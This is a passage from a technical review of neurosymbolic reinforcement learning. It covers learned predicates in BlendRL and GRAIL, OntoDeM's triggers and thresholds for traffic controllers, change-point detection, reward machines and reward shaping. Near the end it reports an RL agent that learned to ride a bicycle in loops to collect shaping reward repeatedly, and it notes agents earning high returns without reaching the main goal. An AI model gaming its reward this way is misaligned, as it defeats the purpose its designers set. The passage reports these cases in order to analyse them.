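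Anyone who tried a few values would notice both errors. The code behind the experiments may differ from the printed examples, or the agent may have learned to compensate for the errors during training. The scores don't show whether either happened, because they measure the whole agent, and the neural policy can compensate for a bad predicate. Researchers could measure the model's errors directly by having people label a sample of game states and counting how often each predicate's output differs from the labels.

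Shindo and colleagues tested the effect of missing objects by removing each object from the list with a probability of between 10 and 50 per cent, and performance fell considerably. If a monkey is missing from the list, the rules can't refer to it, and the blending module may give control to those rules as if nothing were nearby, just when the agent needs the network to dodge. The main experiments avoided this problem by using OCAtari, which reads the objects from the game's memory, so the agent didn't have to recognise them in the image.

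### Learning what a relation means

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) built on BlendRL so that an agent could learn for itself how spatial concepts differ between games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the ladder's platform, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching the flags.

GRAIL gives each spatial predicate a small neural network with about 2,300 parameters. The network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and an object, as fractions of the screen's width and height, and outputs the predicate's value. Because these distances are its only inputs, it can't represent "on the same platform" directly. It can learn that the player and the ladder should be at a similar height, but that rule may fail if a new level spaces the platforms differently.

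Reward alone may give a predicate the wrong meaning. If a rule tells the agent to move right when it is "left of" a ladder, training raises the value of "left of" wherever moving right pays, even if there is no suitable ladder on that side. To keep the ordinary meaning in play, a language model writes a generic draft of each function, and training penalises departures from it:

$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + \left(1-\gamma_{\text{CA}}\frac{t}{T}\right)c_{\text{CA}}\,L_{\text{CA}}$$

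$L_{\text{BlendRL}}$ is BlendRL's training loss, and $L_{\text{CA}}$ measures the average disagreement between the learned function and the draft over a 49 by 49 grid of relative positions. The coefficient $c_{\text{CA}}$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. The penalty fades to zero by the end of training if $\gamma_{\text{CA}}$ is 1 and stays constant if it is 0.

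Training has two stages because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, and it can learn that only through the rules. In the first stage, Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies, switched off the neural policy, fixed the rule weights and rewarded only major achievements such as reaching the young kangaroo. In the second, they froze the learned predicates, brought back the enemies and trained the neural policy and the blending module.

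The first stage gave these average returns:

| Source of the predicate functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert-written | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o draft, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude draft, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o draft | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude draft | 3,625 | 981 |
| No predicates (neural PPO) | 1,045 | 453 |

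In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the draft and the learning to come close to the expert-written functions. The draft mattered much less in Seaquest, where learning from reward alone beat GRAIL with GPT-4o. In Skiing, where scores closer to zero are better, learning raised the score with Claude 4 Sonnet's draft from −5,388 to −5,021 but lowered it with GPT-4o's from −5,171 to −5,253. The scores are averages over three training runs, and Shindo and colleagues report GRAIL at the best of four penalty strengths, which gives it some advantage over methods without that setting. Both language models are now old, so newer ones might write better drafts.

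It is unclear who wrote the "expert" functions. *GRAIL* describes BlendRL's functions as hand-crafted, but *BlendRL*, which shares several authors with *GRAIL*, credits GPT-4o with generating them. If the row labelled "expert" contains model-written code that someone corrected, it shows what a person and a model can do together, and the effort an expert would need to write all the functions remains unknown.

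The table does offer an indirect measure of the drafts' errors. In Kangaroo, using Claude's draft unchanged lowers the score by about 2,800 points compared with using the expert-written functions. The disagreement term $L_{\text{CA}}$ would be a bad measure of error, since the Kangaroo agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the drafts. Shindo and colleagues also mapped where each predicate is active and looked for mistakes. In some runs, "left of ladder" was active for a ladder on another platform. "On ladder" was sometimes strongest near the top platform even when the relevant ladder was further down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Such errors typically appeared when the penalty was too weak. The maps show what kinds of mistakes the predicates make, but not how often those mistakes affect play.

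In the full games, agents often earned a high return without achieving the main goal. With Claude's draft, GRAIL had the highest return in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the young kangaroo only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for BlendRL with its original functions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's draft did so 1.05 times per episode. Learned predicates therefore helped with the main goal in Seaquest and hurt in Kangaroo.

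GRAIL learns what each predicate in a given list should mean in a particular game. A language model still writes the logic programs and the first drafts, and people describe the game and its objectives in the prompts. The list of predicates and the objects also come from outside the agent.

### Which symbols does an agent need?

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, derived the list itself from the agent's skills. Suppose a robot can open a cupboard and take out a bottle. To plan with these skills, it has to know from which states each one can start and in which states it may end. Call the set of possible starting states of a skill $o$ its precondition, $\text{Pre}(o)$. If the robot is somewhere in a set of states $Z$ and carries out the skill, the states it may reach form the image, $\text{Im}(Z, o)$. A plan that uses $o_1$ and then $o_2$ is certain to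 be executable exactly when

$$Z \subseteq \text{Pre}(o_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Im}(Z,o_1) \subseteq \text{Pre}(o_2)$$

Here the robot must be able to open the cupboard from wherever it might be standing, and the bottle must be within reach however the opening turns out. A longer plan must pass the second test again for each additional skill.

A symbol in this theory is a name for a set of states. Konidaris and colleagues proved that symbols for the preconditions and images are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether any such plan can be carried out. The robot needs no symbol for the cupboard's colour unless colour affects one of its skills, as it would if the robot later acquired a skill that works only on red cupboards. For uncertain outcomes, the theory replaces sets with probability distributions and also predicts a plan's expected reward. The researchers built a robot that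 learned its symbols from its own sensor data and used them to plan a manipulation task.

GRAIL's predicates sometimes change in the same way. In Skiing, the learned "left of flag" came to cover positions both left of and above the flag, where a downhill skier still has time to steer right. This is close to a precondition for steering right, which is more useful to the agent than the ordinary meaning of "left". A person who reads the rule without seeing the map would misunderstand it.

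The robot's symbols can be even harder to read. One might stand for a region of joint angles and positions from which the gripper can grasp a handle, and that region has no everyday name. People may also want symbols the agent doesn't need. At the junction, Keep and Switch are always available, so the controller needs no symbol to work out whether it can carry out a plan. If its reward also counts an ambulance's waiting time like any other vehicle's, an ambulance affects its plans only if it moves or queues differently from a van. Under the theory, the controller would then have little reason to have a symbol for "ambulance", although an inspector may look for that symbol first.

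## When does the symbolic layer step in, and how are its thresholds and preconditions set?

OntoDeM doesn't need every method all the time. For example, filling in missing waiting times is worthwhile only if many are missing, and possible only if the ontology has a rule for estimating them. Ghanadbashi calls the missing data a trigger, meaning a measured condition that activates a method, and the rule a precondition, meaning something the method can't work without. If half the waiting times are missing but nobody has written the rule, the trigger condition is met but the agent can't carry out the method.

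The thesis gives a trigger and a precondition for each method. The last six rows of the table concern goals, rewards and actions.

| Method | Trigger | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Building the schema | Complexity of the data above a threshold | A domain ontology that sensor data can map to |
| Abstraction | Noise reaches a threshold | Values for the broader concept |
| Sampling | Noise reaches a threshold | Importance weights |
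| Augmentation | Share of missing data above a threshold | Rules that link unknown values to known ones |
| Expansion | Distance between successive schemas above a threshold | Values for the new properties, and rules that link them to the schema |
| Observation masking | Number of inputs above a threshold | Neighbours and properties of the concepts in both ontologies |
| Automatic goal selection or generation | Schema distance above a threshold, or reward outside a set range | Threshold values, importance weights and the previous observation |
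| Adaptive reward definition | Schema distance above a threshold | Properties that the ontology marks as desirable or undesirable |
| Reward augmentation | Reward outside a set range, or overdue | Measurements from before and after each action |
| Action masking | Number of available actions above a threshold | Constraints that define which actions are feasible |
| Action exploration | Reward outside a set range, or importance of the observation above a threshold | A ranking of concepts, and rules that link actions to rewards |
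| Action and execution prioritization | Importance of the actions above a threshold | Rules about order or priority |

These guidelines are for designers. Ghanadbashi describes them as an offline tool and leaves to future work a version that the running agent could apply. In the Dublin traffic study, the controller used augmentation when waiting times were missing, sampling when they were noisy, action prioritization when special vehicles arrived, and action exploration after a road closure. The results show how well each method worked once someone had matched it to a problem, but not whether an agent could identify the problem itself.

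Some of the triggers are a poor guide even for a designer. Action masking removes infeasible actions, but it activates when the number of available actions is large. The junction controller has only two actions, Keep and Switch, so it would probably never reach the threshold, even though conflicting green lights are dangerous however few actions there are.

### Testing for a significant change

Automatic goal selection runs its own tests while the agent is working. The method lets an agent keep its goal, adopt another or create a new one. It first checks whether anything significant has changed, which requires a positive result on at least one of three tests: the reward, the difference between successive states and the importance of what the agent observes.

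The reward test is positive if the reward falls below a low threshold or rises above a high one. The thesis defines these as the minimum and maximum rewards that the agent can receive, but no reward could fall outside those limits, so the thresholds presumably mark the range of normal operation. At a junction, that range has to be wide, because when ten cars that have each waited 40 seconds move off, their waiting times return to zero and the reward is about +400. A crash that leaves 60 cars stationary adds 300 seconds of waiting in five seconds, for a reward of −300. The test can detect the crash if −300 is below the low threshold, but it can't detect an ambulance at a red light, which lowers the reward by only 5.

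For the second test, the agent calculates

$$D^t = \left|V(v^{t-1}) - V(v^t)\right|$$

where $v^t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $V$ turns it into a single number. Ghanadbashi leaves the choice of $V$ open, and a lot depends on it. Suppose $V$ is the number of waiting cars. If eight cars are waiting on the northern road and two on the eastern road, and a moment later it is the other way round, $D^t$ is 0. The test also misses gradual changes. If a closed lane makes the queue grow by two cars with every cycle of the lights, it can go from 5 cars to 45 in 20 cycles without any unusual difference between one step and the next.

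OntoDeM's earlier abstraction stage can also hide sudden changes. If it has replaced a real queue of 60 cars with the usual 5, the state test will compare 5 with 5 and detect no change.

The importance test is better suited to the ambulance because it is positive when a concept with a high importance weight appears, even if the reward and the queues are normal. But the result depends on how engineers have described the ambulance. In the earlier example, adding a minor fact lowered the ambulance's weight from 0.7 to 0.575, so it would no longer count as important with a threshold of 0.6.

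The agent also sums the weights of everything it observes and compares the total with the highest total it has seen under its current goal. If each vehicle contributes its own weight, ten ordinary vehicles with weights of 0.3 each outweigh the ambulance. Heavy morning traffic can then set a maximum that an ambulance on an empty road at night won't exceed, so only the check on individual concepts can detect that ambulance.

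### Comparing successive schemas

The guidelines also use a measure of change that compares the names in the agent's observation schema and ignores the values. This is the Jaccard distance, the share of all the elements in two sets that the sets don't have in common:

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the arrival of an ambulance adds two elements, *Emergency* and *Ambulance*, to a schema of 8. The old and new schemas share 8 of 10 elements, so the distance is $1 - 8/10 = 0.20$. If the schema had 80 elements before the ambulance arrived, the distance would be $1 - 80/82$, or about 0.024. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore detect the ambulance only in the smaller schema. Engineers who extend the ontology so that the agent observes more concepts make the trigger less sensitive, unless they also lower the threshold. They could instead count the new elements, which gives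 2 in both cases, or weight the elements by importance so that a new lane marking counts for less than an ambulance.

The distance ignores values, so it is 0 when a queue grows from 5 cars to 60, provided the schema already includes queues. It is also positive only at the moment of change. In the small schema, it is 0.20 when the ambulance arrives, 0 while it waits and 0.20 again when it leaves. The agent therefore has to remember that the ambulance is still there, and it must not treat the departure as a new emergency. Lost messages make this harder, because an ambulance whose signal drops out for a step seems to leave and come back.

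### False alarms and flickering

Suppose a trigger fires by mistake in 1 per cent of steps, and that the steps are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The controllers in Ghanadbashi's synthetic traffic grid act every five seconds, so 100 steps take a little over eight minutes. A day has 17,280 steps, so a test with a 1 per cent error rate gives about 173 false alarms a day. In practice, successive readings resemble each other and false alarms come in clusters. This makes eight minutes without a false alarm more likely but doesn't change the daily average. Using several tests, any of which can raise the alarm, increases the rate of false alarms to about 3 per cent of steps for three independent tests with error rates of 1 per cent each.

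If real events are rare, most alarms will be false even when the test is quite good. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 steps, and the test detects 90 per cent of events but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the steps without one. The expected result over 1,000 steps is 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alarms in the agent's log would correspond to real events.

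The harm from a false alarm depends on the method. If the agent starts augmentation when no data are missing or faulty, there is nothing to fill in or replace. An unnecessary change of goal could hold up traffic on a whole road, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before changing goals.

A measurement that hovers around its threshold causes flickering. Suppose augmentation runs whenever more than 20 per cent of waiting times are missing, and the share alternates between 19 and 21 per cent. The network then receives estimates at one step and gaps at the next. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means having separate levels for switching on and off, as many thermostats do. Augmentation might start at 25 per cent and stop at 15, and anything in between would leave it as it was. Ghanadbashi's algorithms don't include this. (The low and high reward thresholds are the two ends of a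 normal range.)

With hysteresis, whether augmentation is running depends on past readings as well as current ones. At 20 per cent, for example, it could be on or off. The agent should therefore receive the on/off state as an extra input, and the log should record it so that anyone can reconstruct what the network received.

Requiring several positive results in a row also reduces false alarms. If errors are independent and occur 1 per cent of the time, requiring three in a row lowers the rate to one in a million but adds a delay of ten seconds. This requirement would disable the schema-distance trigger, though, because an ambulance's arrival makes it positive for only one step.

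### Choosing the thresholds

Ghanadbashi recommends setting a threshold by analysing historical data, trying various values, and looking for a balance between sensitivity and stability that produces the desired behaviour.

Designers can estimate a threshold's false-alarm rate from historical data. If the reward was below −250 in 1 per cent of ordinary steps, a lower limit of −250 will give a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, as long as traffic stays similar. Designers can't use the same data to estimate how often the agent will detect an event that has never happened. They can simulate crashes and ambulances, but the resulting detection rate applies only to events that resemble the simulated ones.

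A single threshold may also be wrong for much of the day. A reward of −250 could be normal at 8 a.m. and a sign of serious trouble at 3 a.m. The ontology already has concepts for parts of the day, so it could store a different threshold for each.

Ghanadbashi doesn't test how sensitive the results are to the thresholds. The experiment descriptions don't include numerical values for the reward range, the state difference or the importance threshold, and the thesis leaves a systematic comparison of values to future work. It is therefore unclear whether the reported improvements depend on careful tuning or would hold for almost any reasonable choice of thresholds.

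### Detecting change statistically

Statisticians have long studied how to detect a change quickly without raising too many false alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts Page's CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", among the foundations of this work. Instead of judging each measurement separately, CUSUM adds up small deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

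Here $x_t$ is the latest measurement, $\mu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance for random variation. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

This would catch the slowly growing queue that the state-difference test missed. Let $x_t$ be the queue's growth over one traffic-light cycle, with $\mu = 0$, $k = 1$ and $h = 5$. A queue that grows by two cars per cycle adds 1 to the sum each time and sets off the alarm in the sixth cycle. A single chance increase of three cars raises the sum to 2, and two average cycles bring it back to 0. A designer still has to choose $k$ and $h$ by trading false alarms against delay, but can measure both.

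Similar methods exist in reinforcement learning. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites Salkham and Cahill, who used moving averages of rewards to detect changes in traffic. The paper separates detection from adaptation, since detecting a change in traffic doesn't determine how to respond to it. One method it describes responds by resetting the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the agent's parameters during training.

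Monitoring can fail if the agent's usual actions don't reveal the change. Suppose the controller almost never gives a small side road a green light, and a fallen tree blocks the way across the junction for cars coming from that road. Until the controller tries that light, its data look the same as before, so no threshold can detect the blockage. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes this kind of information-theoretic failure in passive detection, which a more powerful statistical test can't fix, and proposes that agents intervene to gather evidence.

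*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) builds such interventions into a learner for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and its choices don't affect the next situation. A good learner soon settles on the best options and collects little data about the others. The method therefore makes the agent try selected options at set intervals and tests whether their average results have changed. With more frequent trials, the method detects changes sooner but increases regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option.

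*DARLING* (2026) extends the idea to full reinforcement learning, where actions do affect what happens next. The program keeps separate records of the rewards and next states that follow each action in each state. At a probing frequency of 0.05, it collects test data in every twentieth episode and otherwise runs a standard learning algorithm. When it detects a change, it restarts learning. The analysis gives an upper bound on the combined probability of false alarms and late detections, whereas OntoDeM's thresholds come with no such bound.

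A statistical detector would be far too slow for an ambulance, because it needs repeated data from after the change, and by then the ambulance has gone. Restarting the learning would also discard everything the controller knows about ordinary traffic. An ontology that includes ambulances can identify one from a single correct reading, and the log can record the reason for the alarm. A statistical detector is better suited to a road closure that lasts for hours, especially if the ontology has no concept for it. Both tests could run side by side, although their false alarms would add up.

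### Mixing two policies

Triggers switch methods on and off, but action exploration can be more gradual. It mixes a policy based on the ontology with the learned policy, as BlendRL mixes its rules and its network. The ontology's policy has a weight of $\alpha(t)$ and the learned policy has $1-\alpha(t)$, where $\alpha(t)$ depends on how often unforeseen events have occurred up to time $t$. In Ghanadbashi's only example, an event every two minutes gives $\alpha(t)$ a value of 0.5.

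The value 0.5 seems to be the number of events per minute. If the same events were counted per second, the weight would be about 0.008 and the ontology would have almost no influence. If they were counted per hour, it would be 30, which is too large to be a share. Even counting per minute fails in the synthetic traffic grid, where the lower of the two rates for special vehicles is three every two minutes. The ontology would have a weight of 1.5 and the learned policy −0.5, so an action that only the learned policy favours would get a negative probability.

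One way to remove the unit is to use the share of time during which an unforeseen event is in progress. If an event starts every two minutes and lasts one minute, the weight is 0.5 whether time is measured in seconds or hours. The share of decision steps in which an event begins would also keep the weight between 0 and 1, but it would depend on the length of a step. With five-second steps, an event every two minutes gives a weight of 1/24, or about 0.04.

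Even with a sensible unit, the past frequency of unforeseen events is a poor indicator of whether one is happening now. The weight is 0 before the first such event, so the agent initially ignores the policy meant to handle it. In the Dublin study, the accident happens about halfway through a 2,000-second simulation. If the agent counts events per minute and starts from zero in each run, the accident raises the weight only to about 0.06. But after many emergencies, the ontology's policy keeps a large share of the decisions even when the road is quiet.

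BlendRL avoids this problem because its blending weight depends on the current state. A junction controller could similarly use the estimated probability that an unforeseen event is in progress as its weight. The weight could be close to 1 when the controller recognises an ambulance, and rise more gradually as statistical evidence of a road closure builds up.

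## How can an ontology choose, change or create an agent's goals?

When OntoDeM's tests detect a significant change, the agent may need a different goal. Ghanadbashi's methods let it choose a goal from a list or create one by comparing the present with the past. They also let it derive reward functions from the ontology or add a bonus to the existing reward.

### Choosing a goal from a list

Engineers write a list of pairs $(v, d)$, which Ghanadbashi calls the goal set. Each pair is a rule that lets the agent adopt goal $d$ if it observes $v$. Forward chaining finds the rules whose conditions hold.

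A junction might have three such rules. In ordinary traffic, the goal is short waits for everyone. If an emergency vehicle is at a red light, the goal is to clear a path for it. If a crowd of pedestrians is waiting, the goal is to let them cross. When an ambulance and a crowd arrive together, both special rules match. The agent then decides by its preferences and constraints, or by comparing the importance weights of the concepts that differ between the rules. With weights of 0.7 for the ambulance and 0.65 for the crowd, the agent chooses to clear a path for the ambulance.

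The minor fact that lowered the ambulance's weight to 0.575 in the earlier example would now give the pedestrians priority. Engineers could avoid this by ranking the goals directly, which the method allows because preferences can also break ties.

After choosing a goal, the agent updates its reward function to match, perhaps by multiplying the ambulance's waiting time by 10. This doesn't immediately change its policy, because the network's Q-values still estimate returns under the old reward. A controller that acts every five seconds makes only 12 decisions in a minute, far too few for DQN to learn a new policy before the ambulance has gone. The controller therefore needs either a policy already trained for this goal or a rule that picks the action directly, such as Ghanadbashi's ambulance rule, whose conclusion is the action Switch.

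Goal-conditioned learning prepares a policy for several goals by giving it the goal $g$ as an extra input, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (2025) presents an extension to Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, that adds goals to environments built without them. The extension handles goal selection in a separate module, so an ontology could in principle select the goals. The controller would still need training with ambulances in simulation, because a goal absent from training would be an unfamiliar input.

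### Creating a goal from the previous state

If no rule in the goal set matches, OntoDeM creates a goal of returning to an earlier state. It does this with a state-similarity reward,

$$R'_t = \frac{1}{D^t}$$

where $D^t$ is again the difference between successive values of $V$, the number that summarises an observation. The smaller the difference, the higher the reward. Domain experts decide how to combine it with the ordinary reward, and they may give it priority.

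Ghanadbashi describes the aim as a return to a "previous known state", but the formula compares each observation with the one immediately before it. Suppose $V$ is the length of a queue, which is 4, 4, 20 and 20 cars at four successive steps:

| Step | Queue | Difference from preceding step | $1/D$ | Difference from a stored queue of 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
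| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | undefined | 16 |

At step 4 the jam persists, so the difference is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids this, but the reward for the persisting jam is then 1, the highest possible.

The formula also discourages the agent from shortening a queue. Suppose that after step 4, Keep would leave 20 cars in the queue and Switch would reduce it to 12. With the corrected denominator, the agent earns $1/(1+0) = 1$ for Keep but only $1/(1+8) \approx 0.11$ for Switch.

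The remedy is to store the last normal observation, $v^*$, when the alarm sounds, and keep it as the reference until the event is over:

$$R'_t = \frac{1}{1 + \left|V(v^*) - V(v^t)\right|}$$

With a stored queue of 4, the reward is $1/17 \approx 0.06$ for Keep and 0.11 for Switch, which correctly ranks Switch higher. The thesis's printed algorithm doesn't include this step, because it takes only the current and preceding observations. The program used in the experiments may still store a reference state.

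With a fixed reference, the reward still depends on $V$. If four cars are waiting and an ambulance joins them, $V$ rises from 4 to 5. If the agent then lets one ordinary car through, $V$ returns to 4 and the agent gets the full similarity reward while the ambulance is still waiting. The earlier state may also be a bad target. After a lane closes for the afternoon, the old traffic flow may be impossible to restore, and the controller would do better to find the best flow that the remaining lanes allow.

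OntoDeM uses backward chaining to maximise the similarity reward. But backward chaining can't find the action that brings the queue back to 4 unless a rule links actions to queue lengths, so engineers have to supply knowledge about how to undo the change.

In the synthetic traffic grid, this knowledge is a rule about congestion. Under the rule as printed, a road counts as congested if a stationary vehicle is on one of its lanes, so a single car at a red light is enough. The experiment, however, creates congestion with lines of more than ten vehicles. The agent then tries to maximise the position coordinates of the vehicles on that road, which means getting them moving. This is a sensible goal, but it doesn't require any comparison with an earlier state.

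### Reward machines

The ambulance example needs a reward that changes when the ambulance arrives and again after it leaves. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) notes that people usually have to program the reward function anyway, but the learning algorithm treats it as a black box. A reward machine gives the learner access to the structure of that program.

A reward machine uses a set $P$ of propositional symbols, which are statements such as "ambulance detected" that are true or false at each step. A labelling function $L$ determines which of them are true after the environment moves from state $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$. The machine itself consists of

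$$(U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r)$$

where $U$ is a finite set of machine states and $u_0$ is the initial one. The function $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state, and $\delta_r$ assigns a reward function to each machine state. At every step, the agent receives the reward

$$r = \delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$$

and the machine moves to

$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

A machine for the junction could have three states:

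| Machine state | Reward function | Event | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All waiting times count equally | Ambulance detected | Emergency |
| Emergency | The ambulance's waiting time counts tenfold | Ambulance has crossed | Recovery |
| Recovery | Waiting times on the road that had to stop count double | That road's queue has gone | Ordinary |
| Recovery | As above | Ambulance detected | Emergency |

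If none of the listed events happens, the machine stays where it is.

Suppose an ambulance has waited 10 seconds at a red light on the northern road while eight cars are driving through on the eastern road. If the controller keeps the phase, the ambulance waits another five seconds. If it switches, the ambulance's waiting time drops to zero but the eight cars each wait five seconds. Leaving aside the yellow phase and later rewards, the two actions earn:

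| Machine state | Keep | Switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | −5 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| Emergency | −50 | 100 − 40 = +60 |

The preferred action changes from Keep to Switch because the reward function has changed.

In an emergency, an engineer could get the same result without a machine by always counting each ambulance ten times. The machine becomes useful in Recovery, where the reward depends on something that has already happened. Two moments with identical queues can have different rewards if an ambulance has just crossed in one of them. The machine also compensates for lost messages, because it stays in Emergency until the ambulance has crossed, even if the ambulance's signal drops out for a step.

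The policy needs the machine state as an extra input to choose well. Toro Icarte and Klassen point out that reward machines have the expressive power of a regular language, which allows loops, sequences and conditions. Reward machines can't count without limit. For example, if the eastern road can lose any number of green phases, no finite machine can give it back exactly as many as it lost.

Toro Icarte and Klassen also use the machine for counterfactual reasoning. Because the program contains every reward function, it can calculate what one real step would have earned in each machine state. If the controller chooses Keep in the example above, it can learn from both rewards, −5 and −50. This greatly reduces the practice needed, but it doesn't help when the first ambulance arrives. A step without an ambulance earns the same reward in Ordinary and Emergency, so recalculating its reward doesn't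 teach the network how ambulances affect traffic.

### Unreliable labels and learned machines

A false report of an ambulance does more harm in a machine with memory than in an ordinary reward function. In the ordinary function, the error disappears with the next correct reading, but the machine stays in Emergency because the crossing that would end that state never happens. An engineer could add a time limit or track the probability of each machine state.

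A single alarm has only about an 8 per cent chance of being real, given the error rates in the previous section's rare-event example. If a real ambulance would still be there at the next step and the errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the probability to about 89 per cent. The agent could weight the reward functions by these probabilities, so that a single report would have only a small effect. However, the errors may not be independent, since a faulty receiver may well repeat its mistake.

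*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the harder problem of learning the reward machine itself when labels are unreliable. It cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2020) and Verginis and colleagues (2024) on learning reward machines and policies together. Learning the machine means engineers don't have to write out its states and transitions, but the data must include the relevant events. For example, a controller that has never encountered an ambulance can't learn from its own experience that it needs an Emergency state.

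A language model could draft a state machine from general knowledge, much as GPT-4o drafted the predicates for BlendRL. People would have to check the draft, because swapping the labels "ambulance detected" and "ambulance has crossed" would put the machine into its emergency state only after the ambulance had crossed. If the machine had only four transitions, they could find that mistake by tracing one ambulance through the transition table.

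### Deriving rewards from good and bad properties

Ghanadbashi's adaptive reward definition extends a reward machine while the agent is working. It extracts a subsumer, a more general description that covers the concepts and properties in the observation schema. The subsumer becomes a new event, and the agent adds a transition to a new machine state.

The ontology then supplies the reward. It marks properties with a positive, negative or neutral "belief", which here means that more of the property is good, bad or irrelevant. For a property $f$ and a constraint $H(f) \leq 0$, the thesis gives the rule

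$$a = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a \in A} f & \text{if the belief is positive} \\ \arg\min_{a \in A} f & \text{if the belief is negative} \end{cases}$$

Neutral properties don't contribute. In a job shop, for instance, the agent might maximise a machine's working time as long as the machine holds no more than six orders.

Ghanadbashi uses the method in a simulated factory with 16 machines. The scheduling agent moves through six locations, where it picks in turn an order, a work area, a group of machines, a machine, an order from that machine's queue and a sink, which takes the finished order away. It observes different properties at each location. The first subsumer includes due dates, waiting times and priorities. At the second location, the agent observes properties such as distance and machine count, so it extracts a new subsumer and adds a new state to its reward machine. *Advancing Sustainable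 Manufacturing* (2024) also uses an ontology-based adaptive reward machine for job-shop scheduling.

The ontology marks a late due date as good, and a long waiting time and a high priority as bad. If these properties belong to the order that the agent selects, an agent following the rule above would choose the order with the latest due date, the shortest wait and the lowest priority, which is wrong on all three counts. Ghanadbashi explains that the agent should process urgent orders first and keep those with late due dates for later. This makes sense if the properties describe the orders that remain after the selection. Suppose three orders are due in 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 seconds. Taking the first leaves an average due date of 4,000 seconds, and taking the last leaves 2,000, so the agent maximises the average by selecting the most urgent order. An ontology therefore needs to specify which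 things a good or bad label applies to, because applying it to the wrong things reverses the goal.

Labels may also depend on circumstances. A long working time is good for a machine when there are many orders, but less so when the machine is due for repair. A label is useful only if the agent's action can affect the property. In Ghanadbashi's example, the number of machines in a group can't serve as a reward for choosing a machine, because the choice doesn't change that number.

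Each machine state can have one learner, or several that have different rewards and vote on the action. For the factory's first choice, the voting version has separate learners for due date, waiting time and priority. If order A is nearly overdue but order B has waited slightly longer and has slightly higher priority, B could win by two votes to one. Plain voting doesn't account for how much worse a delay would be for A.

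Time is again a problem with separate learners, because when an unforeseen event creates a new machine state, that state has a reward function but an untrained learner. The scheduler can train its learners because the same locations come up with every order. A junction controller that creates a state for its first ambulance would have to act in that state before it had learned anything about it, unless it could reuse a policy from another state.

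### A bonus for efficient actions

Reward augmentation keeps the original reward and adds an action's efficiency rate $e$:

$$r' = r + e, \qquad e = \frac{\sum_u iw(c_u)\,y_u}{\sum_u iw(c_u)\,x_u}$$

Here $x_u$ is a value the agent observed before the action, such as a vehicle's waiting time, $y_u$ is the change afterwards, and $iw(c_u)$ is the concept's importance weight. *Handling uncertainty in self-adaptive systems* (Ghanadbashi, Safavifar and colleagues, 2023) includes this bonus in a model for rare events.

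Suppose an ambulance has waited 20 seconds on the northern road, and three cars have waited 10 seconds each on the eastern road, where the light has just turned green. The ambulance has weight 0.7 and each car has weight 0.3. The denominator is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 30 = 23$. Counting reductions in waiting time as positive, one five-second step gives:

| | Keep | Switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambulance's waiting time | rises by 5 s | falls by 20 s |
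| Cars' total waiting time | falls by 30 s | rises by 15 s |
| Efficiency rate $e$ | (9 − 3.5)/23 ≈ 0.24 | (14 − 4.5)/23 ≈ 0.41 |
| Original reward $r$ | +25 | +5 |
| Augmented reward $r'$ | 25.24 | 5.41 |

The bonus favors the ambulance but is far too small to change the preferred action in this example. The original reward is in seconds, while the efficiency rate is a ratio that can't exceed 1 when waiting times fall. An engineer would have to multiply the bonus by more than 115 to change that, and the thesis gives no such multiplier. The thesis also lists the ambulance rule under reward augmentation. That rule derives Switch directly, so it could produce the desired behaviour without the bonus.

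The general definition also does not specify the sign of a change. Ghanadbashi's traffic example refers to a reduction in waiting vehicles, which suggests the reading above. If a program used only the size of the change, leaving all four vehicles to wait another five seconds would earn a bonus of $8/23 \approx 0.35$.

### Which bonuses change the best policy?

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to help an agent learn, can go wrong. In an experiment Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, an agent being trained to ride a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop because doing so earned the extra reward repeatedly.

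Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a number for each state, its potential. A bonus is potential-based if it has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first, so for bounded potentials

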